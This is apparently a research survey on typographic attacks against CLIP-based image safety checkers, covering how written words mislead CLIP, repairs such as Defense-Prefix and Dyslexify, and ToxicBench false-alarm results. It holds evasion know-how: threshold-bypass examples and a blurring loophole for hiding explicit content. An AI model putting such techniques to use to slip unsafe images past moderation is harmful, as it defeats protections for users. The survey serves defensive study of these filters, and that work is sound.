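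A word can mislead CLIP without erasing the object from the encoder's output. LLaVA, a family of models that answer questions about pictures, uses a close relative of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as its image encoder. Handwritten words lowered that encoder's accuracy by 65 points when it was tested alone, but lowered the accuracy of the LLaVA version with the largest language model by only 14. Much of the information about the object must therefore have remained in the encoder's output. However, LLaVA receives separate features for each patch of the image, while a CLIP-based checker usually receives only a single embedding for the whole image.

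### When the word names none of the candidates

In *SCAM*, the misleading word is always one of the two possible answers. A nude photograph with "landscape" written across it is a different case, because the Stable Diffusion checker has no landscape concept that the image could match instead. The most relevant experiment for this case is in *Language-biased image classification* by Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), which borrowed its design from psychological tests of how printed words slow people down when they name pictures.

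The team used two lists of labels, one with 12 broad categories such as "animal" and one with 138 specific ones such as "dog". They wrote each of the 150 words across the middle of each of 274 pictures, in red with a white border, which made 41,100 combinations. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 then had to choose a label from one of the two lists. Lemesle and colleagues counted how often its choice differed from its choice for the same picture without a word:

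| Labels to choose from | Word is on the list | Word comes from the other list |
|---|---|---|
| 12 broad categories | 93% | 28% |
| 138 specific categories | 74% | 41% |

Taking the word off the list of answers removes a large part of the effect, but far from all of it. Some of the remaining changes come from related meanings, as when "dog" makes CLIP choose "animal". Such links account for 36% of the changes in the first row and 46% in the second. In the other cases, roughly a fifth of all combinations, the new label had no such connection with the word. Even meaningless text can apparently change CLIP's choice of label. The invented words "atipol" and "alipil" did so in 27% and 28% of cases and a random string of letters in 18%, compared with 58% for "animal".

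Part of this effect may come from the words covering the middle of the picture, since the team had no version with a blank patch in the same place. Changes were also more common where CLIP had already been unsure. With 138 labels, several of them for people, even a small shift can change CLIP's choice to a similar label. Neither 28% nor 41% is an estimate of how often a harmless word gets an unsafe picture past a safety checker. However, ViT-B/32 was the least affected of the three OpenAI encoders in the *SCAM* table, so ViT-L/14 might well have done worse.

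Lemesle and colleagues also compared the embeddings. Adding the same word to different pictures made their embeddings more similar, whatever the pictures showed. But embeddings of pictures from the same category were still more similar to each other than to the rest. This is roughly what one would expect if a word shifted every embedding in a common direction, which lends some support to the simple addition of vectors in the earlier worked example.

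Qraitem and colleagues searched 12 million web pictures and captions for text and logos that push CLIP towards a class, excluding any text that spelled out the class name. They counted a success only if CLIP still classified the picture correctly with a mask over the same spot, to rule out errors caused by covering part of the picture. "Retirement" and the misspelling "senors" were among the strings that pushed faces towards "senior", and "Katsu" worked for Japan. Success rates reached 90% in some settings, and OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable of the model types they tested. The attack used tens of thousands of candidates and searched for the best position, so the rate is close to a worst case. Still, the results show that a list of forbidden words would miss many of the strings that can mislead CLIP.

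The same word on hundreds of pictures would be easy for a moderator to spot, so researchers have tested attacks on sets of ImageNet pictures in which no word appears twice. Taking the similarity between words and pictures into account when pairing them raised success on CLIP by 21% compared with random pairing. The researchers had hateful-content detectors in mind as one use of CLIP, but they attacked only ImageNet classes, and again they mostly tried to make CLIP choose a specific class.

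### Picking a class and passing a threshold

In a contest like *SCAM*, the word wins if

cos(image, word) > cos(image, object)

The word can achieve this by raising the left side, by lowering the right side or by doing some of both. A checker that blocks a picture when its similarity to a stored concept exceeds a threshold depends on the right side alone. Imagine a checker that has to block clocks, with "clock" as its only concept and a threshold of 0.20. These similarities are invented:

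| Picture of a clock | "clock" | "taxi" | Contest | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a word | 0.25 | 0.15 | right | blocks |
| With "taxi", case A | 0.23 | 0.27 | wrong | blocks |
| With "taxi", case B | 0.18 | 0.21 | wrong | passes |
| With "taxi", case C | 0.19 | 0.18 | right | passes |

In case A, CLIP scores the word's label well above the object's, but the checker still works correctly. In case C, CLIP names the object correctly, but the checker misses it. The accuracy figures in *SCAM* record only which label scored higher, so ViT-L/14's 60% error rate could occur with very few misses by the checker or with a great many. Neither rate can be calculated from the other.

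The inference to false alarms is stronger. An alarming word such as "porn" names something on the Stable Diffusion checker's list, so when a picture becomes more similar to the word, the score the checker uses also rises. A successful typographic attack also gives some idea of how high that similarity gets. If the picture's similarity to the object's name is still above 0.20 when its similarity to the word overtakes it, then both are above 0.20, and most of the checker's thresholds are at or below that level. *SCAM* did not measure this directly, since it tested everyday words and traffic terms and used averages over 32 sentences, while the checker stores single words and short phrases.

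That difference in wording could matter. Lemesle and colleagues repeated their test with other sentences around the labels. For specific words and labels, the rate of changed answers was 66% with "a red word label over a picture of a X" and 88% with "a text that says X". A bare "nude" or "nsfw" doesn't specify whether the picture should show the thing or the word. They got the lowest rate, 35%, by naming the printed word in the sentence and asking what was behind it. A checker could use that sentence only after reading the word by some other means.

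*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested a decision with an actual threshold, using a simulated household robot that fetches objects. A conventional detector labels the objects in the camera image, and CLIP overrules it when the similarity between part of the image and the name of the requested object exceeds a threshold. The researchers placed stickers with that name around the rooms. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 trials, and in some of them the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 80%. The researchers had also added the CLIP step themselves, because the robot's standard software was not vulnerable. The decision still has the same form as the Stable Diffusion checker's, with the sticker corresponding to the alarming word. The experiment did not test anything like a harmless word that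 hides something from the checker.

Unlike the other checkers, Q16 chooses between two text embeddings. The two-way tasks of Qraitem and colleagues, such as deciding whether a face is smiling, therefore resemble it fairly closely. In those tasks too, the text that changed CLIP's choice was not the name of either answer. But Q16's two embeddings are learned, so these tests don't show which printed words would make it more likely to classify an image as acceptable.

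To estimate how easily an unrelated word could make a checker miss an unsafe picture, we still need to know how far the word lowers the picture's similarity to its own contents. The public *SCAM* photographs could be used to measure this for ordinary objects, because each has a twin with a blank note. Anyone could run ViT-L/14 on both versions of a clock photograph, for example, and record the change in similarity to "clock" instead of the top-scoring label. The drop for "nude" might be larger or smaller, but even a rough distribution of such changes could be compared with the margins by which real unsafe pictures exceed the checker's threshold.

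## Changing the encoder so that words count for less

When CLIP labels a clock "taxi" with that word written beside it, the cause could be that CLIP read the word, or that the lettering covered part of the picture and made it look unusual. The blank notes in *SCAM* control for the paper but not for the ink. A more direct test is to remove the model's ability to read and show it the same picture again. If it now labels the picture "clock", reading caused the mistake.

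Several teams have weakened CLIP's ability to read words in images, mostly to try to stop those words from misleading it. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested any of these fixes on a safety checker with misleading words. The results come from object recognition, so any conclusions about safety checkers are inferences.

### Training on pictures without text

The simplest approach is to keep text out of the training pictures. Cao and colleagues ran a text detector over their 1.1 billion image-caption pairs, then trained models of the same design for the same number of steps on four versions of the data. The first version contained every pair. The second contained only the pairs in which the detector found no text, about 0.7 billion, and the third was a random sample of the same size, used as a control. The fourth kept all the pictures but blurred the text to make it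 unreadable.

ImageNet-Atr, the test set built for this work, consists of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's evaluation set, each with a wrong class name written somewhere on it. The wrong name is usually that of the class OpenAI's CLIP was most likely to confuse with the right one, which makes the test harsh.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Atr |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
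| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All pairs, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| 0.7 billion without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The model trained without text lost 2 points when words were added, and the one trained on a random sample of the same size lost 32. Both were tested with the same words in the same places, so hiding parts of the picture can explain only a small share of the 32-point loss. With the larger ViT-L/14 design, the losses were 2 and 34 points.

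Pictures with text also differ from other pictures in their subjects, since they include more book covers and advertisements. Filtering them out therefore changed the mix of subjects in the training data as well as reducing the number of words. Blurring the text instead keeps the original mix, and it produced a gain of only 10 points. The gain may have been smaller because text detectors miss some words. Filtering discards a picture if the detector finds any text in it, while blurring leaves every missed word legible, next to a caption that may repeat it. Cao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

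This repair needs a complete training run, which used 256 of Google's TPU chips. It produces new text and image encoders, so a checker built on the old CLIP could not keep any of its stored vectors. Researchers have since mostly tried to change existing models.

### A learned word in front of the label

In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) changed the text and left both encoders as they were. They put an invented word, DP, before each class name, so that CLIP compares a picture with "a photo of a DP dog" instead of "a photo of a dog". DP is a single vector that enters the text encoder where a word's vector normally would, and training adjusts only that vector.

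The training used pairs of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, one ordinary and one with a wrong class name added. For each pair the loss was

loss = −log p(right class | picture with wrong word) + 3D

The first term trains the prefix so that the picture is classified correctly despite the word. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it compares the class probabilities for the ordinary picture with and without the prefix. It keeps "DP dog" close in meaning to "dog". When Azuma and Matsui left D out, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 60.9% to 55.4%.

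The existing collections of real attacks had only 171 and 110 photographs, so the pair also made RTA-100, with 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories, each with a misleading label attached. They tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on ten ordinary datasets, on the same ten with words pasted in, and on the three collections of photographs:

| Method | Ordinary | Pasted words | Photographed words |
|---|---|---|---|
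| CLIP unchanged | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Learned layer on CLIP's output | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| Partly retrained image encoder | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The prefix raised accuracy by 9.61 points on pasted words and 17.70 on photographed ones, and lowered it by 0.64 on ordinary pictures. On RTA-100 alone, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 58.0%. The second and third rows are earlier repairs that change the image embedding. One of them, the learned layer, lost 12 points on ordinary pictures.

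Defense-Prefix provides weaker causal evidence than retraining because it leaves the image encoder's ability to read unchanged. But it does extend the earlier result from LLaVA, which receives features for each patch, to the single embedding that a checker receives. The prefix doesn't change this embedding, so whenever the prefix corrects an answer, the embedding must already have contained the information about the object.

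In later tests, the method worked less well on some larger models. In a 2026 comparison of five encoders, it raised accuracy on the 171-photograph collection from 46.2% to 84.4% on ViT-B/16, but only from 42.5% to 50.0% on ViT-bigG/14, the largest of the five.

Of the four main CLIP-based checkers, only the one shipped with Stable Diffusion compares pictures directly with the text embeddings of words. Its owner could replace the stored embeddings with new ones for "DP nude" and the other prefixed concepts. The prefix's effect on "nsfw" or "18+" is less clear. Azuma and Matsui trained it on names of objects, where it has to separate a dog from the word "dog", but "nsfw" doesn't name a visible object. The prefix can't help the LAION NSFW detector or the MultiHeaded classifier, because they use no text embeddings. It can't be added to Q16's two learned vectors either, because they contain no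 class name.

### Switching off the parts that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) changed the image encoder itself. A vision transformer such as ViT-L/14 keeps a vector for each patch of the picture, plus an extra one called the class token, whose final state becomes the image embedding. In every layer, units called attention heads copy information between these vectors. Each head divides its attention among them in shares that add up to 1. Information about a word in the picture can reach the class token only if some head copies it there.

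To find out where this happens, the team trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer, one set to name the object and another to name the word pasted over it. Information about the object built up gradually through the network. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers but rose steeply in the second half, until the classifiers could name it with over 99% accuracy. The rises came from the attention layers, so the team looked for the heads responsible.

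They took 10,000 photographs with little text in them and added words along the bottom edge, so that they knew which patches contained lettering. Each head then got a score:

score = Σ (attention to text patches / attention to all patches)

The sum is over the pictures, and the attention is from the class token in that head. In ViT-B, most heads did not attend preferentially to the text, but a few in the second half of the network scored more than two standard deviations above the average.

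A high score shows only where a head looks. The next step therefore checks what each head does:

1. Take the heads in order of score, highest first.
2. Switch off the next head and measure accuracy on pictures with misleading words. If accuracy doesn't improve, turn the head back on and skip it.
3. If it does improve, check ordinary pictures too. Keep the head off if accuracy there is still less than 1 point below the original model's, and otherwise stop.
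4. Stop as well after ten skipped heads in a row.

Switching a head off means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The head still passes information between patches, and no weight in the model changes. The procedure selected 8 heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in the larger models, at most about a tenth of each model's heads.

For ViT-L, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with pasted words rose from 51.9% to 72.2%, while accuracy on the same classes without words fell from 79.8% to 79.5%. The pasted words had lowered accuracy by 28 points before the change and lowered it by 7 afterwards, so these 29 heads account for roughly three quarters of the drop. On RTA-100, the same model's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 71.0%. Across five model sizes, the gains on photographed words ranged from 9 to 31 points. ViT-L had the largest losses on ordinary pictures, at 1.7 points on types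 of aircraft and 1.2 on kinds of food.

### Whether reading was really the cause

Hufe and colleagues also varied the strength of the selected heads instead of only switching them off. They fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value α and scaled its attention to the patches to add up to 1 − α. At α = 1 the class token gets no information from the patches through these heads, and at α = 0 all of its attention goes to the patches. Misleading words became steadily less effective as α rose and more effective as it fell. This is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because an accidental side effect of switching heads off would be unlikely to work in both directions.

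In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (November 2026) used a related method to test whether switching off almost any heads in the later layers makes CLIP less sensitive to words. For each of five models, they drew 20 random sets of late heads, each as large as the set their method had chosen. Switching off the random sets raised scores on pictures with misleading words by at most 7.9 points on average, and lowered them in three of the five models. Switching off the chosen heads raised scores by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest. The random sets also did much more harm on ordinary pictures, lowering scores by 4 to 12 points on average.

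Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of the method, from July, in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They counted how often CLIP chose the misleading word as well as how often it was right. For ViT-L/14 on RTA-100, switching off the chosen heads cut choices of the misleading word from 39.0% to 21.2% and raised correct answers from 54.6% to 68.9%. The rise in correct answers was about 80% of the fall in choices of the misleading word, and a rise in other mistakes accounted for the rest.

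However, these heads may respond to more than readable words. In the November study, Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes and got almost the same ranking of heads in ViT-B/16, with a correlation of 0.98, so the heads seem to detect the look of writing whether or not it means anything. Plain borders without any writing also gave a partly similar ranking in that model, so some of its "reading" heads may just attend to the edges of pictures. The borders did not give a similar ranking in the larger ViT-H/14.

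The experiments give strong evidence that reading causes most of CLIP's errors on these tests. Retraining without text and switching off heads both support this conclusion, and the two methods have little in common except that they weaken reading. Whether reading also causes many errors in safety checkers is a separate question. Liu and colleagues plot the similarities to the object's name and to the misleading word before and after the repair, which is the kind of measurement needed for a safety checker, but they do so for only two pictures, a boar labelled "cauliflower" and a melon labelled "pot".

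### Newer methods and a simple blur

Dyslexify's search took 6.5 hours for ViT-L on a high-end graphics processor, although the team says a much smaller sample of pictures finds nearly the same heads. The July method needs 14 seconds for a model of that size. It scores each head by how strongly text patches drive its output, not just by how much attention they get, and it needs no labels on the pictures. The November study compared the various methods on five versions of CLIP that the OpenCLIP project trained on LAION-2B. These are its results for ViT-L/14, the size that several checkers use:

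| Method | Ordinary | RTA-100 | 171 photographs | 110 photographs | Words added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 54.6% | 46.2% | 60.9% | 58.2% |
| Defense-Prefix | 79.8% | 62.9% | 77.2% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Dyslexify | 79.5% | 69.3% | 60.6% | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| November method | 79.6% | 66.2% | 70.0% | 67.3% | 72.8% |
| November method, gated | 79.8% | 64.7% | 67.5% | 65.5% | 73.1% |

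The new method does best on average across the five models, but mainly because of its results on the larger ones. At this size, Dyslexify still beats it in three of the four tests with words. Results on the two small collections are erratic and probably shouldn't decide which method is better.

The gated version in the last row decides for each picture which reading heads to switch off. It measures how strongly each head is contributing and switches the head off only if that contribution exceeds the head's average on pictures without text by a set number of standard deviations.

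In the Dyslexify paper, a much simpler defence did better than Dyslexify itself. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each picture, blurred whatever it found and gave the result to the unmodified CLIP. With pasted words, ViT-L got 75.1% right, against 72.2% for Dyslexify, and blurring also did better at the other four model sizes. It changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 points. However, the detector has to run on every picture, whereas a Dyslexify model needs no extra computation once it is made. The pasted words were also in three standard fonts, which should make them easy to detect. In a safety checker, blurring could create a loophole, because someone could write a word across the explicit part of a photograph and get that part blurred too.

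None of these results comes from a test against an attacker who knows about the defence. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible because nobody can optimise written words with gradients, the usual tool for attacking neural networks. That seems too strong, because an attacker can search by trial and error, as Qraitem and colleagues did with ordinary CLIP. Liu and colleagues name warped lettering, handwriting and very faint text as plausible ways around their method.

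### Why a checker would need recalibrating

Hufe and colleagues describe their models as drop-in replacements. That is reasonable for a program that picks the best label from a list, but not for a safety checker with stored thresholds. The small losses on ordinary pictures don't show that those thresholds will still work. CLIP turns similarities into class probabilities by dividing exp(s/τ) for each label by the sum of these values over all labels, as in its training loss.

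Suppose a change to the encoder lowers every similarity by 0.02. Every term in the softmax then contains the extra factor exp(−0.02/τ), which cancels, so the probabilities and the accuracy stay the same. But an explicit picture whose similarity to "nude" was 0.205 now has 0.185, which is below the Stable Diffusion checker's threshold of 0.19 for that concept, so the picture passes even with no words on it.

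If the shift were uniform, setting δ, the adjustment the checker already adds to every score, to 0.02 would restore the old decisions. But a real change to the encoder will shift the scores for some pictures and concepts more than others. A head that mostly responds to text may also contribute to the encoding of pictures without text, and that contribution would be lost too. Somebody would have to collect labelled pictures, run them through the new encoder and choose the thresholds again.

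Defense-Prefix has the same problem. Its training loss depends only on class probabilities, so nothing in the training keeps similarity scores for "DP nude" at the same general level as those for "nude".

The work differs from checker to checker:

| Checker | After switching off heads in the image encoder | With Defense-Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Keep the 17 text embeddings, reset the thresholds | Compute new text embeddings, reset the thresholds |
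| LAION NSFW detector | Recompute its training embeddings and retrain | No use |
| MultiHeaded | Recompute embeddings for its 800 pictures and retrain | No use |
| Q16 | Learn the two vectors again | No direct use |

For the last two checkers this is a small job. Retraining the LAION detector requires its training set of about 682,000 pictures or a similar set, and its stored mean and variance would no longer be correct. Azuma and Matsui also point out that changing the encoder makes any precomputed image features outdated. For LAION's collection, that would mean repeating the week of computation.

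Hufe and colleagues released modified versions of OpenCLIP models, but the Stable Diffusion checker uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which has a different embedding space. The checker's stored concepts would therefore be meaningless in the released models. Repairing the checker's own encoder would require running the search for reading heads on OpenAI's weights, which looks straightforward but isn't among the published results.

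Gating could reduce the problem, because a picture's embedding is unchanged if no head exceeds its limit, and the old thresholds still apply. How often that happens depends on the limit, which the November study chose separately for each model from values between 0.25 and 3 standard deviations. At 0.25, a head would switch off for about 40% of pictures without text, if its contributions are roughly normally distributed. Pictures that trigger the gate would need thresholds that suit their changed embeddings. Blurring avoids most of these problems because it doesn't change the encoder and alters only the pictures that the detector flags.

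### The nearest tests

Hufe and colleagues mention content moderation as a use of CLIP, but the specialised application they tested was medical. WhyLesionCLIP, a version of OpenCLIP's ViT-L for skin lesions, can classify them as benign or malignant. Misleading words lowered its accuracy on one set of melanoma pictures from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4%. Accuracy without the words rose slightly, to 84.4%. Like a safety checker, this model has to recognise a harmful category that someone may want to hide, and Dyslexify worked after the team searched for the reading heads again in this model. But the model chooses between labels and doesn't use a fixed threshold, which a change to the encoder could make unsuitable.

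*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested changed encoders on the detection of sexual images, but the attack was faint noise spread over the pixels, not words. The test used a new checker, which held 1,500 labelled pictures in three groups (neutral, pornographic and an in-between class) and gave each picture it checked the label of the stored picture with the most similar embedding. With ordinary CLIP, the checker recognised 91.6% of pornographic pictures without the noise but only 4.2% with it. With an encoder trained to resist noise, it recognised 92.2% without the noise and 75.0% with it.

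This design needs no separate recalibration, because the new encoder also computes the embeddings of the stored pictures and there is no threshold to reset. But the share of neutral pictures that the checker classified as pornographic rose from 4.0% to 7.2% without any attack. So a changed encoder can cause more false alarms on ordinary pictures even if it catches as many explicit ones, and a change meant to reduce the effect of words might do the same. The gain against noise is little evidence that the encoder would resist words, because words are large, legible and part of what CLIP learned to recognise.

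Newer checkers that use a full vision-language model may benefit less from these repairs, because the patch vectors can still carry information about the words. In July, Liu and colleagues switched off reading heads in the image encoders of seven vision-language models, and accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading words rose by an average of 0 to 1.7 points.

### Harm that lies in the words

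A checker whose encoder can't read can't flag a slur on a mug or a threat written on a wall. Hufe and colleagues measured how much reading ability the modified models lost, using a standard test in which CLIP has to match a picture of a word to the right entry in a short list. ViT-L's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.5%, and ViT-H's from 63.5% to 51.3%. The modified models can therefore still read a little, which is the worst outcome for some checkers because they could miss many threats and still react to some misleading words. The November study did not measure the effect on reading.

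Whether losing the ability to read text matters depends on the site's policy. A site that only wants to block nudity might gladly accept the loss, although its checker could no longer use words that make a picture permissible, such as the title of a breast cancer campaign. A site that bans hate speech could not accept it, because the meaning of overlaid text can make a harmless-looking picture unsafe. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes Google's image safety classifier, makes this point and places such harm outside what the classifier is built to detect. Cao and colleagues accept that their model may lose the ability to read, and they recommend a separate OCR system for the text.

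A checker could also use both the original encoder and a repaired one, and block a picture if either flags it. That should catch nudity that the original misses because of a harmless word in the picture, while still catching any slurs that the original catches. It would not reduce false alarms, because every picture that the original blocks would stay blocked.

Another possibility is an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture, as described in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026). In tests on ImageNet pictures with the name of a wrong class written in the middle, an instruction to ignore the text made the encoder harder to mislead. With a different instruction, the embedding represented the text instead. A checker could embed each picture twice, once to judge the scene and once to judge the words, and apply a separate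 rule to each. It would need new thresholds or newly trained classifiers for both embeddings.

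## Tests of alarming words on otherwise harmless images

Researchers have tested ordinary safety checkers, without repaired encoders, on pictures that contain offensive words. The main source is ToxicBench, a benchmark that Kumar and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They tested whether existing detectors notice when an image generator writes insults or sexual terms into a picture. Their results are also the best available evidence of how often an alarming word gets a harmless scene blocked, although the study wasn't designed to measure that.

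### The ToxicBench results

Kumar and colleagues used Detoxify, a program that rates how toxic text is, to score 2,954 English slurs from two public lists, and kept the 437 that scored above 0.9. They inserted these words into 218 scene descriptions, such as a little panda holding a sign or a photographer in a printed T-shirt, which gives 95,266 possible prompts. The descriptions are harmless apart from the inserted words, which range from "imbecile" to sexual terms and slurs against particular groups.

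Five image generators drew such scenes. The team ran three detectors on the pictures: the MultiHeaded classifier, the Stable Diffusion checker, and their own pipeline, which extracts any written text with OCR software and scores it with Detoxify. The first three columns of numbers give the share of pictures that each detector flagged. The last column, from the preprint's appendix, gives an F1 score for how well the generator spells offensive words. The score is high only if OCR finds most of the word's characters and few others.

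| Generator | MultiHeaded | Stable Diffusion checker | OCR with Detoxify | Spelling (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 6.63% | 27.45% | 49.66% | 42.5 |
| Infinity | 9.67% | 31.23% | 64.78% | 76.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 13.95% | 33.18% | 76.43% | 92.6 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.40% | 34.32% | 60.64% | 84.4 |
| FLUX | 16.24% | 46.45% | 90.83% | 97.4 |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the Stable Diffusion checker's results to CLIP, which links the contents of a picture to text and so lets the checker recognise some offensive words it wasn't designed to find. This is probably right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the MultiHeaded classifier also uses CLIP and flagged far fewer pictures from every generator.

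The difference may come from how the two checkers decide. The Stable Diffusion checker compares pictures directly with word embeddings, whereas the MultiHeaded classifier learned from pictures that probably contained little legible writing. The Stable Diffusion checker may also just be less accurate. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), it agreed with human labels on 59.0% of 400 generated images, compared with 73.5% for the MultiHeaded classifier, though these figures don't separate false alarms from misses.

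### Whether the words caused the flags

The published detection rates cover only pictures with offensive words, so it is unclear how much of the 46% for FLUX is due to the words. Measuring their effect would also require the rate at which the checker blocks the same scenes with harmless words. For example, if it blocked 5% of pictures of pandas holding a sign that says "puzzle", the offensive words would account for about 41 percentage points, but if it blocked 40%, they would account for only about 6.

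The checker can have a high block rate even on images without words. It blocked 53% of the swimsuit pictures of Donald Trump that Rando and colleagues generated, which is higher than any of its rates in ToxicBench. Pandas and photographers seem less likely to cause this kind of mistake, but Rando and colleagues found their examples without a systematic search, so the examples don't show which subjects avoid it.

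The scenes may also have contained other unsafe content, because the offensive word in the generator's prompt can influence the picture as well as the lettering. If asked for a T-shirt that says "masturbated", a generator that spells badly might draw something sexual instead of the word. Blocking that picture would be correct even under a policy that covers only nudity. The table doesn't distinguish such pictures from harmless scenes with a rude word in them.

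A much better test could use pairs of pictures that already exist. To train generators to write something inoffensive when asked for a slur, Kumar and colleagues paired every offensive word with a harmless one suggested by GPT-4, then made pairs of pictures that are nearly identical except for the lettering. They saved a generator's intermediate results while it drew the offensive version and reused them for the harmless version. Running the Stable Diffusion checker on both pictures in each pair would show how often the word alone changes the decision. Anything sexual that the offensive prompt had brought into the scene should appear in both pictures, so it shouldn't explain a difference between the two decisions. The training pairs are part of the public benchmark, so the test wouldn't require generating new images.

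### Spelling and the choice of words

If the checker responds to the words, it should block more pictures from generators that spell well. This holds at the extremes, where FLUX spells best and has the highest block rate, while SDXL spells worst and has the lowest. There is no clear pattern in between. Stable Diffusion 3 spells better than DeepFloyd IF but has a slightly lower block rate. It spells nearly as well as FLUX, but its block rate is 13 points lower.

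The OCR pipeline may be a better guide than the F1 score to whether a picture contains a recognisable offensive word, because a single wrong letter can turn a slur into nonsense while barely changing the F1 score. The checker's block rate divided by the pipeline's rate is between 43% and 57% for all five generators, which is less variation than in the block rates, which range from 27% to 46%. This is roughly what one would expect if the checker blocked about half of the pictures with a readable offensive word and few of the others. But a generator that follows its prompt closely might both spell better and draw more sexual scenes, which would produce a similar pattern. With five generators, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

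An average over 437 words could also hide large differences between them. The checker's 17 concepts are all sexual, and one is "fuck", which forms part of several words in the test. The checker might block nearly every picture with a word containing it and almost none with "imbecile", or it might block about a third of both. An operator could give users a short list of words to avoid in the first case, but such a list wouldn't help much in the second.

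### Slurs without a scene

A smaller test removes the scene altogether. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, made 23 images that show nothing except a racial slur or a hateful slang term, and 39 that show hate symbols such as the swastika. These were the raw material for a study of optical illusions, but the team also ran several moderation tools on the images directly:

| Tool | Slurs flagged | Symbols flagged |
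|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 15 of 23 (65%) | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| Q16 | 16 of 23 (70%) | 33 of 39 (85%) |
| Google SafeSearch | 0 of 23 | 6 of 39 (15%) |

Under a nudity policy, all 15 of the Stable Diffusion checker's flags on slurs are false alarms, because an image containing only a word can't contain nudity. The number is surprising because the terms were chosen as hate speech and the checker has no concept for hate. CLIP may place slurs close to "fuck" or "nsfw" because they appear in similar captions. If so, non-sexual words can also trigger the checker, and its list of concepts is a poor way to predict which words will.

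This test has no harmless words either, so the checker could in principle be reacting to any large word on an empty background. The symbols offer a partial comparison, since each image also shows a single prominent thing, and the checker passed 30 of the 39. A more direct control would be the word "table" in the same lettering, which somebody could try in a few minutes. With only 23 words, the 65% rate is also compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 80%, and the team picked common slurs rather than random ones.

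For the main study, Qu and colleagues had Stable Diffusion draw forests, deserts and other harmless scenes in which the light and dark areas form one of the slurs. Human annotators noticed the slur straight away in 248 of these pictures. In another 356 they needed help, such as a blurred or shrunken copy. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 6.9% of the first group and 0.8% of the second, compared with 65% of slurs in ordinary lettering. The team attributes this drop to CLIP's encoder responding mainly to the scene's fine detail and missing the larger pattern. This suggests that a word has to look like normal writing to cause many false alarms.

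The illusion study also partly makes up for the missing control in ToxicBench. The checker blocked only 3.0% of the study's 1,860 generated pictures, some of which contained hidden hate symbols, so generated scenes alone don't seem to trigger it often. The offensive words therefore probably caused most of the flags in ToxicBench, though they may not have done so through the lettering. In ToxicBench the slur was in the prompt and could have changed the scene as well, whereas in the illusion study the slur entered the generator as an image and the prompt described only the scene.

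### Q16 and offensive writing

Q16 is meant to find offensive content of any kind, so its flags on the slurs are correct. For someone using it only to keep out nudity, all 16 would be false alarms.

Q16 flagged 23.4% of the illusions in which people saw the slur immediately and 19.1% of those in which they didn't. The difference is small, so something other than the slurs probably caused most of the flags, perhaps the scenes themselves or the strange look that the hidden pattern gives them. Reporting only that Q16 caught a fifth of hidden slurs would therefore overstate its ability to detect them.

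The evidence from real photographs is anecdotal. Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 on about 1.7 million pictures from OpenImages, a collection of labelled photographs, and it flagged 43,395, or 2.5%. They used an automatic captioning program to describe the flagged pictures and looked for descriptions that were unusually common among them. One was graffiti with inappropriate text, which fits with the offensive writing they had found among flagged ImageNet pictures. But Q16 may flag graffiti whatever it says, and they didn't compare these pictures with ones of inoffensive graffiti.

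A slur is also easier to detect than a sign that is offensive only because of the scene around it. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested Q16 and the MultiHeaded classifier on pictures in which a harmless scene and a harmless sign combine into something offensive. Both did little or no better than passing every picture or blocking every picture would.

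False alarms from words could also affect research. According to *UnsafeBench*, many studies use Q16 to measure how often image generators produce inappropriate pictures. A new generator that spells offensive words clearly could get a worse score than an older one that garbles them, even if both draw the same scenes. The worse score is reasonable if the study measures offensive content in general, but misleading if readers take it as a measure of nudity or violence.

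### When a flag counts as a mistake

Kumar and colleagues count every flag as a success, so by their standard the Stable Diffusion checker does badly, missing between 54% and 73% of the pictures with offensive words. Under a policy that covers only nudity, a flag on a harmless scene is a false alarm, so the checker's flag rate of 27% to 46% is too high. The ranking of the two CLIP-based checkers also reverses, because the MultiHeaded classifier's low flag rates become an advantage.

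The MultiHeaded classifier's published overall rates may overstate the problem for such an operator, because they combine all five of its outputs. A slur might trigger only the hateful output, which the operator could ignore.

Many real policies lie between these two. A site might ban racial slurs and explicit sexual language but allow mild insults. Its checker would then be wrong to block the panda with "imbecile" on its sign, but right to block one with a racial slur. Calculating an error rate for this site would require separate results for each word.

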